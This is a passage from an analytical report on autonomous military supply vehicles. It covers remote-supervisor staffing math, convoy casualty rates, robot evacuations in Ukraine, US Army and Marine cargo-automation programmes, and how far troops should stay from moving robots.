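P = (aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᵏ ÷ k!)

where k is the number of supervisors and a is the average number of vehicles that would be receiving help at any moment if there were always a supervisor free.

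The same formula shows how much supply units could gain by sharing operators. Suppose 14 units each have five robots and one operator, and each robot needs help 7 percent of the time. Then a is 0.35 for each unit, and the operator is busy for 26 percent of requests. If the units pool their 70 robots and 14 operators, a is 4.9, and all the operators are busy for only 0.04 percent of requests. With ten operators, the figure is 1.7 percent. The pool can give quicker help with fewer people because many of the 70 robots are unlikely to need help at the same time.

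The formula in that last step again assumes that requests are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, and that they arrive at random at a steady average rate. Hickert and colleagues did find sudden peaks in their traffic data, including an afternoon spike in Los Angeles, but an ordinary weekday includes nothing like a jammer or a city-wide power cut. Merging is also unusually easy to supervise because the merge points are on the map. The system can call a supervisor before the vehicle reaches one, whereas a fresh crater or a drone appears without warning.

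Five seconds is also a short time for a remote person to understand a new scene. Hickert and colleagues defend the figure with a review of 129 studies, in which more than 80 percent of the mean takeover times were under five seconds, and with Cruise's record of answering 98 percent of requests within three seconds. Much of that takeover research concerns people already sitting in the car, however, and a supervisor may answer a request before understanding it. Hickert and colleagues add that cars rarely accelerate as hard as the calculation assumes, which gives the supervisor more time, and they leave breaks and recovery time between tasks to future research. But even if Los Angeles needed ten times as many supervisors as the study found, 320 people would still replace more than 5,000.

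An army would gain less from a shared pool of operators. Pooled operators must be able to reach distant robots, which rules out short-range ground radio and fibre-optic cable. They would also know less about each route than the unit that uses it every night, so they would take longer to understand a request. A reasonable compromise is for the local operator to answer first and for the pool to take requests when that operator is busy.

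Spreading the pool along the front would protect it against local disruption. If a jammer or a drone attack causes a burst of requests in one sector, operators whose robots elsewhere are running smoothly can help as soon as the affected robots are in contact. But a pool that relies on one satellite network can lose contact with all its robots at once, as would have happened when Starlink failed along the whole front in September 2025. During such an outage, extra supervisors cannot help, and each robot can only follow its lost-link behaviour.

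## What a failed delivery costs

If the failure of a supply robot does little harm, an army can tolerate slow help, long outages and frequent losses. A destroyed robot costs money, whereas soldiers who make the same trip may die. In War on the Rocks, Bidochko writes that mines, drones and difficult terrain often destroy ground robots, but that "losing one doesn't cost another casualty". Whether losing a robot leads to casualties depends on what it was carrying and what people do after it fails.

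### What human deliveries cost

The most detailed figures come from American truck convoys. Eady, Siegel and colleagues (2009), in *Sustain the Mission Project*, a study for the US Army, estimated how many soldiers and civilians died or suffered wounds per convoy in the 2007 financial year:

| Country and cargo | Casualties | Estimated convoys | Casualties per convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, fuel | 38 | 897 | 0.042 (one per 24 convoys) |
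| Afghanistan, water | 15 | 438 | 0.034 (one per 29) |
| Iraq, fuel | 132 | 5,133 | 0.026 (one per 39) |
| Iraq, water | 53 | 3,287 | 0.016 (one per 62) |

The Army kept no count of its convoys, so the study estimated the number by dividing the fuel and water that troops used by the capacity of 16 full trucks. If convoys were only half full, there were twice as many and the casualty rates per convoy were half as high. The study also allocated casualties to each cargo in proportion to its volume, not according to what each attacked convoy was carrying.

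A typical convoy in the study had about 48 people in it, counting drivers, gunners and the crews of four escort vehicles, so at one casualty per 24 convoys, each person had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of becoming a casualty per trip. In 2013 Katherine Hammack, an assistant secretary of the Army, said that one in 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty, according to *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013). She attributed about 20 percent of casualties there to resupply, while Eady and colleagues attributed 10 to 12 percent of Army casualties to it in both wars.

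These rates suggest that the K-MAX prevented fewer casualties than its publicity implied. Its 2,000 tonnes of cargo would have filled about 15 of the study's water convoys, which would have suffered half a casualty in total at the 2007 rate. The K-MAX probably prevented more than that, because convoys to remote outposts were likely to be smaller and to use worse roads.

Ukraine publishes no comparable rate, but medics' accounts suggest the trips are far more dangerous there. The Kyiv Independent reports that vehicles often can't get within 10 to 20 km of the most forward positions, and that soldiers carrying a wounded comrade the rest of the way are slow targets, so one drone can hit several people. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, told Euromaidan Press that evacuating anyone from the battlefield in an armoured vehicle is "practically impossible".

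Soldiers also die when nobody is sent to help them. Asia Times reports that wounded soldiers near Kharkiv wait a week on average for evacuation, and some wait a month. "Winnie", a medic in the 66th Mechanized Brigade, estimates that 80 percent of the soldiers who might have been saved by timely evacuation died at the front. That is one medic's impression, but it shows why a robot that often fails may still be worth sending.

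### The General Staff's 30 percent

The figure that officials and journalists most often quote for the benefit of robots comes from a simulation by the Central Research Institute of Ukraine's armed forces, in which robotic systems reduced a unit's personnel losses by up to 30 percent. A source in Ukraine's General Staff described the simulation to the news site NV in October 2024. According to Defence ReDefined, the source said that combat had already confirmed the result. As an example, he said that small robots handled almost all supply over distances of up to 5 km, but he gave no casualty count.

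Others soon began presenting the model's result as an actual reduction in losses. Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (2024) reported that losses had fallen "to 30%" and called this an almost threefold reduction in its headline. A week later Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, said that robots had reduced losses by 30 percent, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine presents four ground robotic systems for front line* (2024). Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) also presents the reduction as real. Bidochko correctly describes it as a model estimate that applies only to units supported by robots.

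None of these accounts gives the model's assumptions, so the figure can only be checked roughly. Supply robots alone could prevent 30 percent of casualties only if at least that share occurred on trips that the robots replaced. In Iraq and Afghanistan, resupply accounted for 10 to 20 percent of casualties. The share may well be higher in Ukraine, where reaching a position can be more dangerous than holding it. The simulation may also have included armed robots, in which case the 30 percent would not be the effect of supply robots alone.

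### What the vehicle is carrying

The same robot can carry water one night and a wounded soldier the next, and the cost of failure changes with the load:

| Cargo | If it doesn't arrive | If a drone hits it near friendly troops |
|---|---|---|
| Water and food | Troops use their reserves, then someone has to fetch more | The cargo adds little to the danger |
| Ammunition | The position may fall if the enemy attacks | Fire and flying fragments |
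| Mines and demolition charges | Engineering work stops | One explosion can kill everyone nearby |
| Blood | A wounded soldier may die within hours | The cargo adds little to the danger |
| A wounded person | The patient may die or lose a limb | The patient may die |

An unarmed robot is most clearly dangerous when it carries explosives. The 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian bunker with robots carrying 30 kg of explosives each, and the first one blew up the entrance, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*. A supply robot could bring engineers 240 kg of mines and charges. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so eight times as much explosive would do the same damage twice as far away. A crew can reduce the danger by unloading this cargo well short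 of the dugout, but soldiers then have to carry it across open ground.

A light load can matter most. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* that in autumn 2026 an aerial drone flew over a litre of blood to a wounded Ukrainian soldier, who needed it before his 14 km evacuation by ground robot. Losing a kilogram of blood on that flight could have killed him, whereas losing 250 kg of water on an ordinary night might have harmed nobody.

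Even a successful delivery of harmless supplies can get people hurt by revealing their position. Near Kostiantynivka, a robot brought supplies to a wounded soldier who was hiding with two Russian prisoners. Russian forces noticed the robot and attacked with artillery and drones, killing one of the prisoners, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots*. The soldier survived, and a second robot and an evacuation team later brought him out.

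An army that allows unsupervised operation for water but not for passengers has to attach the permission to the load, not the vehicle. The load can change during a mission. In September 2025, a robot was delivering supplies near Kupiansk when drones destroyed a pickup nearby. Once the robot was empty, its crew sent it to collect a critically wounded paratrooper, according to *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025). If the robot had been returning unsupervised under rules for an empty vehicle, someone would have needed a communications link to it to change those rules before the paratrooper was loaded.

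### Six robots for one soldier

The best-known case of robots failing with little harm to people is the First Separate Medical Battalion's rescue of a soldier from a Russian-held settlement in autumn 2025, 33 days after he was injured. The battalion lost six robots, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units, before the seventh brought him out.

The seventh robot had already hit a mine when a drone attacked it on the way out, but an armoured capsule protected the soldier, according to Polskie Radio. The Modern War Institute places the soldier 64 km inside Russian-held territory, but according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*, the battalion gave 64 km as the length of the whole route. The trip took 5 hours 58 minutes at an average of 13 km/h. At that speed, 64 km takes just under five hours, so the robot probably stood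 still for about an hour.

AP's *To protect soldiers, Ukraine uses remote-controlled vehicles for dangerous missions* reports that one platoon's robots cost an average of $9,700 and that Ukrainian models range from about $1,000 to $64,000. Six robots at the average price would cost about $58,000 and six of the most expensive about $384,000, and few people would call either sum too much to save a life.

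If each of the four borrowed robots could have made ten more trips with 250 kg, the neighbouring units lost 10 tonnes of deliveries, and soldiers may have had to carry some of that themselves. Bidochko adds that losing a robot doesn't mean making another trip over the same ground, but this rescue took six more trips after the first failure. Those trips were acceptable because the robots carried nobody on the way in.

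A failed robot can also put people back in danger. In August 2026 a drone knocked out a robot that was on its way to two badly wounded soldiers of the 475th Assault Regiment. Their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, then drove into the kill zone in an unarmoured pickup, without body armour, and carried them out, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian drone knocked out an evacuation robot*. In Afghanistan, when the robot used by Jorge Rivero's bomb-disposal team lost its link, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand.

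Sending another robot avoids that danger but puts a second machine at risk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025), a Ukrainian commander says his unit sent a robot with a winch to free one stuck in mud. The Russians destroyed the robot with the winch, but the stuck one got out.

### Why some of the wounded refuse to ride

"Miami", the platoon commander who spoke to AP, said his unit had evacuated few people by robot, partly because "some refuse to leave because it's dangerous". Robots are slower than cars and usually cross open ground. On most models the patient lies exposed and sometimes has to shoot at drones himself, according to Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026). The robot can also tip over, or lose its link and strand him, as happened to the casualty whose Bizon robot stopped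 near Pokrovsk.

Nobody can treat a wounded soldier while a robot is evacuating him. Artem Yatsenko of the Hospitallers, a volunteer medical battalion, told Glavcom that a soldier with a tourniquet high on the groin could lose the whole leg if he spends hours on a robot. Medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move the tourniquet.

Refusing can be sensible. Suppose the ride has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient. He should stay if he is stable in a deep dugout and has a 5 percent chance of dying while he waits for a better opportunity, but go if he is bleeding internally and has a 60 percent chance of dying there. *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*, a review of medical drones, cites evidence that many military casualties need no critical treatment during evacuation and might suit an aircraft with no medic aboard. But those patients can often wait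 most safely. The patients who most need to leave may be unconscious, so someone else has to accept the risk for them.

### Robots' share of evacuations

Colonel Ihor Plis of the Medical Forces Command told Glavcom that robots carry out 0.25 to 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations at the front. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations, which is compatible with Plis's figure.

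The brigade is unusual in having a whole battalion of ground robots, while Winnie's battalion had none when he spoke to the Kyiv Independent. If the brigade evacuated 50 soldiers a month, all by robot, those evacuations would be 0.25 percent of an army-wide total of 20,000.

The two figures also seem to count different journeys. The brigade counts the trip off the battlefield. Plis's total includes evacuations on foot and by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike and motorcycle, and probably also later stages of a patient's journey, after a robot has handed him to an ambulance. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, evacuated the 600 by robot in its first year. If they alone made up 0.3 percent of the total, the army would have carried out 200,000 evacuations that year, and including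 other units' robot evacuations would raise that number. A total this large is more plausible if it counts several stages per patient, and perhaps sick soldiers too.

Robots therefore probably matter more on the most dangerous stretch than the 0.3 percent suggests, and an average unit can do far less than the brigade's 100 percent.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a position needs 250 kg of supplies, and a commander can send six soldiers on foot or one robot. These numbers are invented for illustration:

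- Each soldier has a 3 percent chance of becoming a casualty on the trip, and the load arrives 90 percent of the time.
- The robot arrives 60 percent of the time.
- After one in ten robot failures, two soldiers go out to recover the machine, at the same 3 percent risk each.
- A missed delivery causes an average of 0.1 casualties at the position, because the troops there are short of supplies.

The expected casualties are

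soldiers: 6 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.19

robot: 0.40 × (0.1 × 2 × 0.03 + 0.1) = 0.04

The robot reduces expected casualties by almost 80 percent, even though it fails four times as often. If 30 percent of trips also destroy a $9,700 robot, the army spends about $20,000 on lost robots for each casualty it avoids. Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the result can be trusted:

| Assumption | Soldiers | Robot |
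|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Soldiers go out after every robot failure | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Each soldier's risk is 0.1 percent, close to the Afghan convoy rate | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A missed delivery causes one casualty | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| A missed delivery causes one casualty, and the commander sends two robots | 0.28 | 0.16 |

If a missed delivery causes more than about 0.6 casualties on average, soldiers become the better choice because they are more likely than a robot to get through. Missing a delivery of water to a well-stocked position causes far fewer casualties than that, but missing a delivery of ammunition during an assault could cause far more. Sending a second robot makes robots the better choice again if the two fail independently, but a jammer or an ambush on the only track could stop both.

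The result also reverses on a quiet route, where the robot's failures outweigh the small risk it spares soldiers. An unreliable robot is therefore most useful when the route is deadly and the supplies are not urgent.

### Trips that commanders would otherwise refuse

Because robots are cheap, commanders order trips on which they would not send people. A commander is very unlikely to send a seventh stretcher team after losing six. Defense News reports that in April 2026 a robot collected a 77-year-old woman near Lyman when drones had made an ordinary evacuation impossible. Many robot trips would otherwise not happen at all, so counting each one as a human trip avoided would be wrong.

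It would take many extra robot trips to cancel the direct reduction in casualties. In the worked example, recovering failed robots causes 0.0024 casualties per trip, compared with 0.18 when soldiers carry the load. At those rates, 75 robot trips would cause as many casualties on the route as one trip on foot. This comparison holds only if robots rarely need recovery and nobody rides on them.

The greater danger may be to the people at the destination. A commander whose robots can bring food and ammunition may keep soldiers in a position he would otherwise have to abandon. UNN's *Russian troops are retreating under the pressure of Ukrainian robotic systems* describes two soldiers who spent over 330 days at forward positions with almost no rotation. The article attributes this to a shortage of soldiers and doesn't mention how they received supplies, but robots make such long stays easier to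 sustain. A count of robot missions would not include casualties during those stays.

Commanders do weigh the risk of losing a robot, however. Asia Times describes the 92nd Assault Brigade debating whether to send one for a wounded man. But Ukraine's points system may encourage less important trips, since units earn points for completed missions and a marginal delivery counts as much as a vital one of the same kind. Before each robot trip, commanders could record whether they would have sent soldiers if they had no robot. Without that record, nobody can tell how many human trips October's 31,398 missions replaced.

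## Working with crewed vehicles, aircraft and troops

Automated supply trucks share roads with crewed ones, cargo drones share airspace with helicopters carrying soldiers, and people walk up to the vehicle to unload it at the end of nearly every delivery. Those people need to know what the vehicle will do next, and someone has to get it moving again if it gets stuck.

### Three ways to crew an automated convoy

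US Army trucks normally carry two soldiers in the cab. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) compares three ways to automate the driving and estimates how much each would reduce the number of soldiers at risk. *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a paper by a Canadian army major, draws on the same study and explains who takes over when a truck can't continue.

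| Design | Who rides in the automated trucks | Reduction in soldiers at risk | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | One soldier in each, monitoring the software | 28% | That soldier |
| Partially unmanned | Nobody, but they follow a crewed lead truck | 37% | A driver who gets out of an armoured escort vehicle |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody, and the lead truck is empty too | 78% | A remote operator, if the link works |

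Removing one soldier from each following truck reduces the number at risk by 28 percent. Removing both reduces it by only 37 percent in RAND's figures, not the expected 56 or so, probably because spare drivers still have to travel with the convoy. Those drivers ride in armoured vehicles, whereas a monitoring driver spends the whole trip in an unarmoured truck, so counting soldiers at risk probably understates the benefit of emptying the trucks completely.

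RAND nevertheless recommended the first design as a bridge to the second, because a soldier already in the cab can drive on within seconds if the truck stops. Otherwise a driver has to walk to the truck, perhaps under fire, while everyone behind it waits. Shawn McKay, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that one truck halted by an obstacle its software can't handle makes the whole convoy vulnerable. If each following truck had a 2 percent chance of such a halt on a trip, the chance of at least one halt would be 8 percent with four followers and 17 percent with nine.

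In 2020, RAND judged the minimally manned design ready for cities and highways but expected the partially unmanned design to need several more years, even for highways. Self-driving software has improved greatly since then, mostly on mapped city streets. McKay worried about unmarked roads, open country, herds of animals and ambushes, which robotaxis rarely or never encounter.

A monitoring driver also struggles to stay alert while nothing happens, as does anyone who supervises good software. McKay (2020) calls the design of the cab's controls and warnings the main technical weakness of the minimally manned convoy. The truck has to show the driver what its sensors detect, give warnings through more than one sense, and signal to people outside what it is about to do. McKay also expects the Army to need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. That could cause a shortage of senior drivers later,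 since they learn the job as beginners.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* adds that, according to RAND, the minimally manned design would raise soldiers' productivity by 38 percent. This appears to be the 28 percent saving expressed another way. If 72 soldiers move what 100 moved before, each moves about 39 percent more, and rounding could explain the difference.

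### How one truck follows another

Perry describes two ways for trucks to follow a lead truck. In the first, the lead truck records its satellite position at regular intervals and sends these positions to the trucks behind. They drive from one position to the next, using radar and lidar to keep their distance and avoid obstacles. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the followers may stop or need a driver. The radar and lidar also emit signals that can reveal the convoy. Many convoys carry jammers against roadside bombs, and these may disable the followers by accident.

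In the second method, each follower uses a camera to track the vehicle ahead and estimates the distance from its apparent size. The trucks don't communicate by radio, the equipment costs less, and any vehicle can lead, so a convoy could change leaders where the road becomes more dangerous. But dust or smoke can hide the vehicle ahead, and vibration on rough ground can blur the picture enough to send the follower off course. Both methods therefore work best with a driver in the cab, who can take over when the software loses track of the truck in front.

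### From leader-follower to ATV-S

The US Army began its leader-follower demonstration in 2017, after years of roadside bomb attacks on its convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan. It fitted automation kits to Oshkosh trucks that carry about 15 tonnes of palletised cargo, and a transportation company received 60 sets for testing. Each crewed truck was to lead four uncrewed ones, and the Army planned to raise this to nine by the 2030s. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reports that the Army then ended the work, paid contractors to convert the trucks back to ordinary ones, and asked industry for a finished product.

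The successor is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). Three firms built prototypes, and two remained by early 2025. Before the soldier trials, Major General Michelle Donahue, who ran the Army's logistics training and development centre, expected truck companies using the system to carry 50 percent more over a sustained period, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). Her forecast is plausible where tired drivers limit how many hours a truck can run, but less so where loading equipment or a single usable road limits deliveries.

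The Army also stopped developing its own driving software for ground vehicles. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed the decision in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) and said that leader-follower work would continue under a new office. In 2026 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics to automate the trucks. SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) reproduces the Army's request for a ten-year production contract, which specifies three modes: moving within a convoy, remote control by a soldier, and following a planned route. One truck could therefore operate under several of the debated arrangements, and commanders would need rules for when to use each.

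Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* reported that the first unit would receive prototypes in late 2027. After the Army chose Carnegie, Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gave an earlier date of about spring 2027. Even on that schedule, the prototypes will arrive a decade after the first demonstration.

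The Army is testing self-driving cars, vans and trucks on two bases, where they will share the roads with soldiers and ordinary traffic. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that people drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map the approved routes. These trials may show how drivers react to an automated truck in front of them, but they involve no enemy and little rough ground.

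### Sharing the air and the landing zone

Military planners keep aircraft apart by assigning each one a route, a band of heights and a time. Crewed and unmanned helicopters can use the same valley if one flies 300 metres above the other, or half an hour later. Pilots also look out for other aircraft and turn away from them. An unmanned helicopter needs sensors to do this, and the sensors that find wires and towers may not be enough. At 110 knots (about 200 km/h), a helicopter that detects a tower 300 metres ahead has over five seconds to avoid it, but it would have less than three to avoid another helicopter approaching at the same speed.

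Unless unmanned aircraft have better sensors, planners have to leave more empty space around them, which means fewer flights on a busy night. The separation also depends on the aircraft staying on its route, and in 2010 a Fire Scout flying over Maryland left its route.

Landing zones are harder to share because everyone converges on one spot. The first helicopter's rotors may raise dust that blinds the pilot of the second, so planners space out the arrivals. They also have to keep clear the route that an unmanned helicopter such as AACUS flies when it abandons an approach. The pilot of a crewed helicopter waiting nearby needs to know this route to stay out of it.

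Optional piloting makes autonomous cargo helicopters easier to introduce. With a pilot aboard, a helicopter can cross civilian airspace that is closed to unmanned flights and test software that nobody yet trusts to fly alone. It can also return to ordinary piloted flight if the software proves unsuitable. But the cockpit takes up space and weight that could have gone to cargo, and operators may never stop relying on the pilot, since even the K-MAX needed one to start its engine.

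### Loading and unloading with no crew aboard

When a crewed helicopter picks up a sling load, a crew member usually watches the hook from a door or hatch and tells the pilot which way to move. On the ground, one soldier gives arm signals. A hovering helicopter builds up static electricity, so a second soldier touches the hook with a grounding rod before a third attaches the load. An unmanned helicopter has nobody at the hatch to see that a soldier has slipped or that a strap has caught, and arm signals are useless unless a camera and software can recognize them. The ground team needs an agreed direction in which to run and a direct voice link to a controller who can move the helicopter away at once.

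A load hung from a hook is the simplest to deliver, because the helicopter can lower it, release it and leave before anyone comes near. Soldiers unloading cargo from inside the helicopter have to work under or close to the rotors, so the helicopter must stay on the ground until someone at the site confirms that everyone is clear. Having it leave on a timer would be dangerous, because unloading takes longer when soldiers are tired or under attack.

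Responsibility for the aircraft also has to pass from one person to another. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026), a company announcement, reports that Airbus and its partners controlled an unmanned UH-72 helicopter from separate locations. On a supply flight, an operator at the base could dispatch the helicopter and a soldier at the destination could take over for the landing. But each may think the other is in charge, so the system should let only one station give flight commands at a time and show both stations which one has control. Anyone at the landing zone should still be able to order a wave-off.

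### Which Marines should own the helicopter

The US Marine Corps is developing two unmanned cargo helicopters of similar size. Lieutenant Colonel Ben Link, who works on the Marines' future aircraft, told Military Times that the requirements for the two helicopters are "very similar". The main difference is which part of the Corps will own them.

| | MARV-EL | Aerial Logistics Connector |
|---|---|---|
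| Owner and operator | Ground force | Aviation units |
| Whom it supplies | The ground force that owns it | The whole air-ground task force |
| Companies involved | Lockheed Martin, Near Earth Autonomy | Airbus with Parry Labs, L3Harris and Shield AI; Near Earth Autonomy |
| Status | Prototype contracts since April 2026 | Trial in the Pacific due in 2027 |

MARV-EL stands for Medium Aerial Resupply Vehicle – Expeditionary Logistics. UNIAN reports that one MARV-EL prototype, based on the small Robinson R66 helicopter, will use Sikorsky's MATRIX software and carry up to 2,500 pounds (1,130 kg) about 185 km, and that the contract is worth $15.5 million.

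A ground commander who owns a helicopter can send ammunition as soon as a company asks for it, without competing with other units for an aircraft. But the ground force then needs its own mechanics, fuel, weather reports and people to coordinate flights with other airspace users. Aviation units already have these, and they can move a helicopter to whichever regiment needs it most, though the infantry might then have to wait while aviators handle a more urgent request.

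In the K-MAX crash of 2013, people on the ground could have warned the pilots about the wind but said nothing. Whoever owns the helicopter, its operators and the troops at the landing zone need to have practised together. Ground ownership may make that easier, since both groups belong to the same force, but an aviation unit is more likely to have someone who recognises a dangerous tailwind.

For the Pacific trial, the Marines want at least two optionally piloted helicopters, one from each of two main suppliers, to fly with a littoral regiment, a unit that fights from islands and coasts. Link said the Marines would use the regiment's experience to refine their requirements. The trial could usefully compare flights the regiment requests through the aviation side with flights it controls directly, measuring how long deliveries take and how often they conflict with crewed flights.

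The US Army has assigned its small cargo drones to aviators, at least initially. Harrison (2025) announced in *Army Awards Initial Delivery of Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* that a combat aviation brigade would assess them. The Army signed a production contract just over three months later, in March 2026.

### Cargo drones on ships

Marines also want to move small loads between ships without using a crewed helicopter each time. In March 2026, they and Navy testers flew the TRV-150C cargo multicopter from an amphibious transport dock, a ship that carries Marines and their landing craft. The Department of War's *Marines Conduct Cargo UAS Shipboard Testing* says the drone completed multiple launches and recoveries during the two-week test, but doesn't give their number, the loads or the weather.

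Landing a drone on a ship is difficult because the deck moves and the superstructure makes the wind swirl. The ship's radars can interfere with the drone's electronics, and a battery fire is far more dangerous on a ship than in a field. The programme office therefore had to get the batteries certified and obtain flight clearances, and the testers worked out procedures for the deck. They began with ship flights because they considered them harder than flights from the shore, which will come later.

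The test showed that such deliveries are feasible, and its organisers describe it as a first step. The next difficulty will be working on a busy deck, where a crewed helicopter's downwash could knock over a multicopter or blow its cargo about, so the deck crew has to clear one aircraft before the other arrives. A drone that needs the landing spot for ten minutes to deliver 50 kg of parts may delay a helicopter carrying two tonnes. The Marines are still considering other designs. *Defense contractors to demo cargo drones for US Marine Corps* (Peck, 2026) reports that companies will show theirs in Alabama early in 2027.

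### Robot companies and battalions in Ukraine

Ukraine has organised its ground robots on a larger scale than any other country. In June 2024 it created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to bring air, sea and ground systems under one command. That November the government paid for its first ground robots and opened the first school for their operators. War on the Rocks reports that the Defence Ministry had also certified seven private schools by mid-2026. That should ease the shortage of instructors, but certified courses can still go out of date because the best methods change every six months.

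Some brigades and regiments put their robots in a dedicated company, typically of around a hundred soldiers. Others, such as the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Lava regiment, put them in a battalion of several companies. A specialised unit gives operators regular practice and keeps enough machines together to justify a workshop. An infantry company with one robot of its own could use it without asking anyone, but would have no replacement when it broke and perhaps only one person who could drive it.

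The specialised unit has to know what the infantry needs and where everyone is. Delta, the battlefield-management software, lets planners see ground robots alongside aerial and naval drones. Officers in the Third Army Corps told War on the Rocks that robots reduced paperwork and gave a shared live picture to the battle captain, the officer who coordinates a unit's operations from its command post. Battle captains could then arrange deliveries directly with other units instead of waiting for approval through the chain of command.

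If the robot's operators, the drone pilots and the infantry all see the same map, a drone already in the air can check the road ahead, and the infantry can come out to unload just as the robot arrives. If each unit keeps its own map, it has to radio what the map shows to the others, and soldiers may wait in the open for a robot that has stopped 3 km away.

Repair close to the front matters as much as the software. A damaged robot that has to travel to a distant factory takes up space on a truck and may be gone for weeks. War on the Rocks argues that units need common controls and components so that they can repair or replace machines quickly. It also warns that armies fighting far from home would have to bring their spare parts, repair teams, communications and recovery equipment with them. The Ukrainian system, by contrast, relies on more than 200 manufacturers inside the country.

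### American infantry and their robots

The US Army has far less experience of this kind. In early 2025, a brigade of its 10th Mountain Division used "robotic mules", small vehicles that carry supplies for soldiers on foot, in the exercise Combined Resolve 25-1 at Hohenfels in Germany. According to Breaking Defense's *Frozen drones and robotic mules* (2025), freezing fog and rain strained the new equipment, and the brigade tried companies that use crewed and uncrewed sensors together to find the enemy ahead of the infantry. Bad weather is a good reason to have both aerial and ground supply vehicles, because ice can ground a multicopter when a tracked robot can still move, though the same weather may turn the robot's route to mud.

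US paratroopers also trained in Germany that year with Overland AI's ULTRA vehicle. Army Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply* reports that the vehicle then supplied 60 mm and 120 mm mortar crews in the exercise Agile Spirit 2025. Supplying mortars is a good test of cooperation because a firing crew uses heavy ammunition quickly and has little time to deal with a robot.

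In *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*, James (2026), the commander of a US airborne supply company, calculates how much one robot could deliver. A machine with a capacity of 600 pounds (270 kg) could carry either 28 cases of rations, about a day's food for an infantry company, or 66 gallons (250 litres) of water, about half a day's supply. A company would therefore need three trips a day for food and water alone. James concludes that crewed trucks should keep working in relatively safe rear areas, while robots cover the dangerous ground ahead.

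He also suggests sending a robot to a hidden supply point where a small patrol can find it later. The patrol then doesn't have to meet the robot at a fixed time, when both would be easier to find. But the patrol needs a way to know that nobody has tampered with the cargo.

James expects robots to reduce the danger of troops firing on their own supply vehicles, since a robot has no crew to hit. But soldiers still can't tell whose robot is approaching from its shape in the dark, because observers have documented at least 32 Russian models of ground robot and Ukraine has many more of its own. Soldiers who destroy a friendly robot would lose their supplies, while an enemy robot could kill them if they let it drive up to the dugout.

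American military robots still need heavy staffing. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Colonel Scott Shaw, then in charge of developing equipment for ground combat units, said some cases need "two Soldiers to one robot". The aim is one soldier for many robots. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that six companies will supply prototype robots for the infantry's last mile of transport, including moving casualties, and that a unit will assess them in early 2027.

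### Keeping clear of the machine

How far soldiers should stay from a moving robot depends on how quickly it can stop. Suppose a soldier walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second without noticing it. The table shows the robot's stopping distance plus the distance the soldier walks before the robot stops. The brakes are the same as before, and so are the delays of 1.5 seconds for a remote driver and 0.2 seconds for a sensor on the robot.

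| Robot's speed | What triggers the brakes | Robot travels | Soldier walks | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | Remote driver | 6.1 m | 4.3 m | 10.4 m |
| 4 km/h | Remote driver | 2.0 m | 3.1 m | 5.1 m |
| 4 km/h | Sensor on the robot | 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |

Slowing to walking pace near troops halves the required separation, and a sensor that detects people reduces it by another two thirds. These distances are minimums because they assume the driver or sensor notices the soldier at once. A remote driver may have no rear-facing camera, and a sensor may miss someone lying in a trench. With explosives aboard, soldiers have to stay much farther away until the robot has stopped and the crew has checked for drones.

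Troops also need a way to stop the vehicle themselves. A button on the robot's body is simple, but a soldier has to stand next to the robot to press it, and that may be the most dangerous place to be. A handheld radio control works from a distance, though an enemy could jam or capture it. Accidental stops, which driving caused on some robots in Ukraine, can also strand a machine in the kill zone. A better arrangement might be a short-range control that works only near the destination, with the operator able to restart the robot once the soldiers confirm they are clear.

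An aircraft can't have the same button, because cutting the engine of a hovering helicopter would drop it on the people below. Its stop control should make it climb away or hold its position, and switch off the engine only once it has landed. This control becomes more important as the vehicle does more without a remote operator, because when a robot arrives with no working link, only the soldiers at the dugout can stop it.

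### What the people at the receiving end can report

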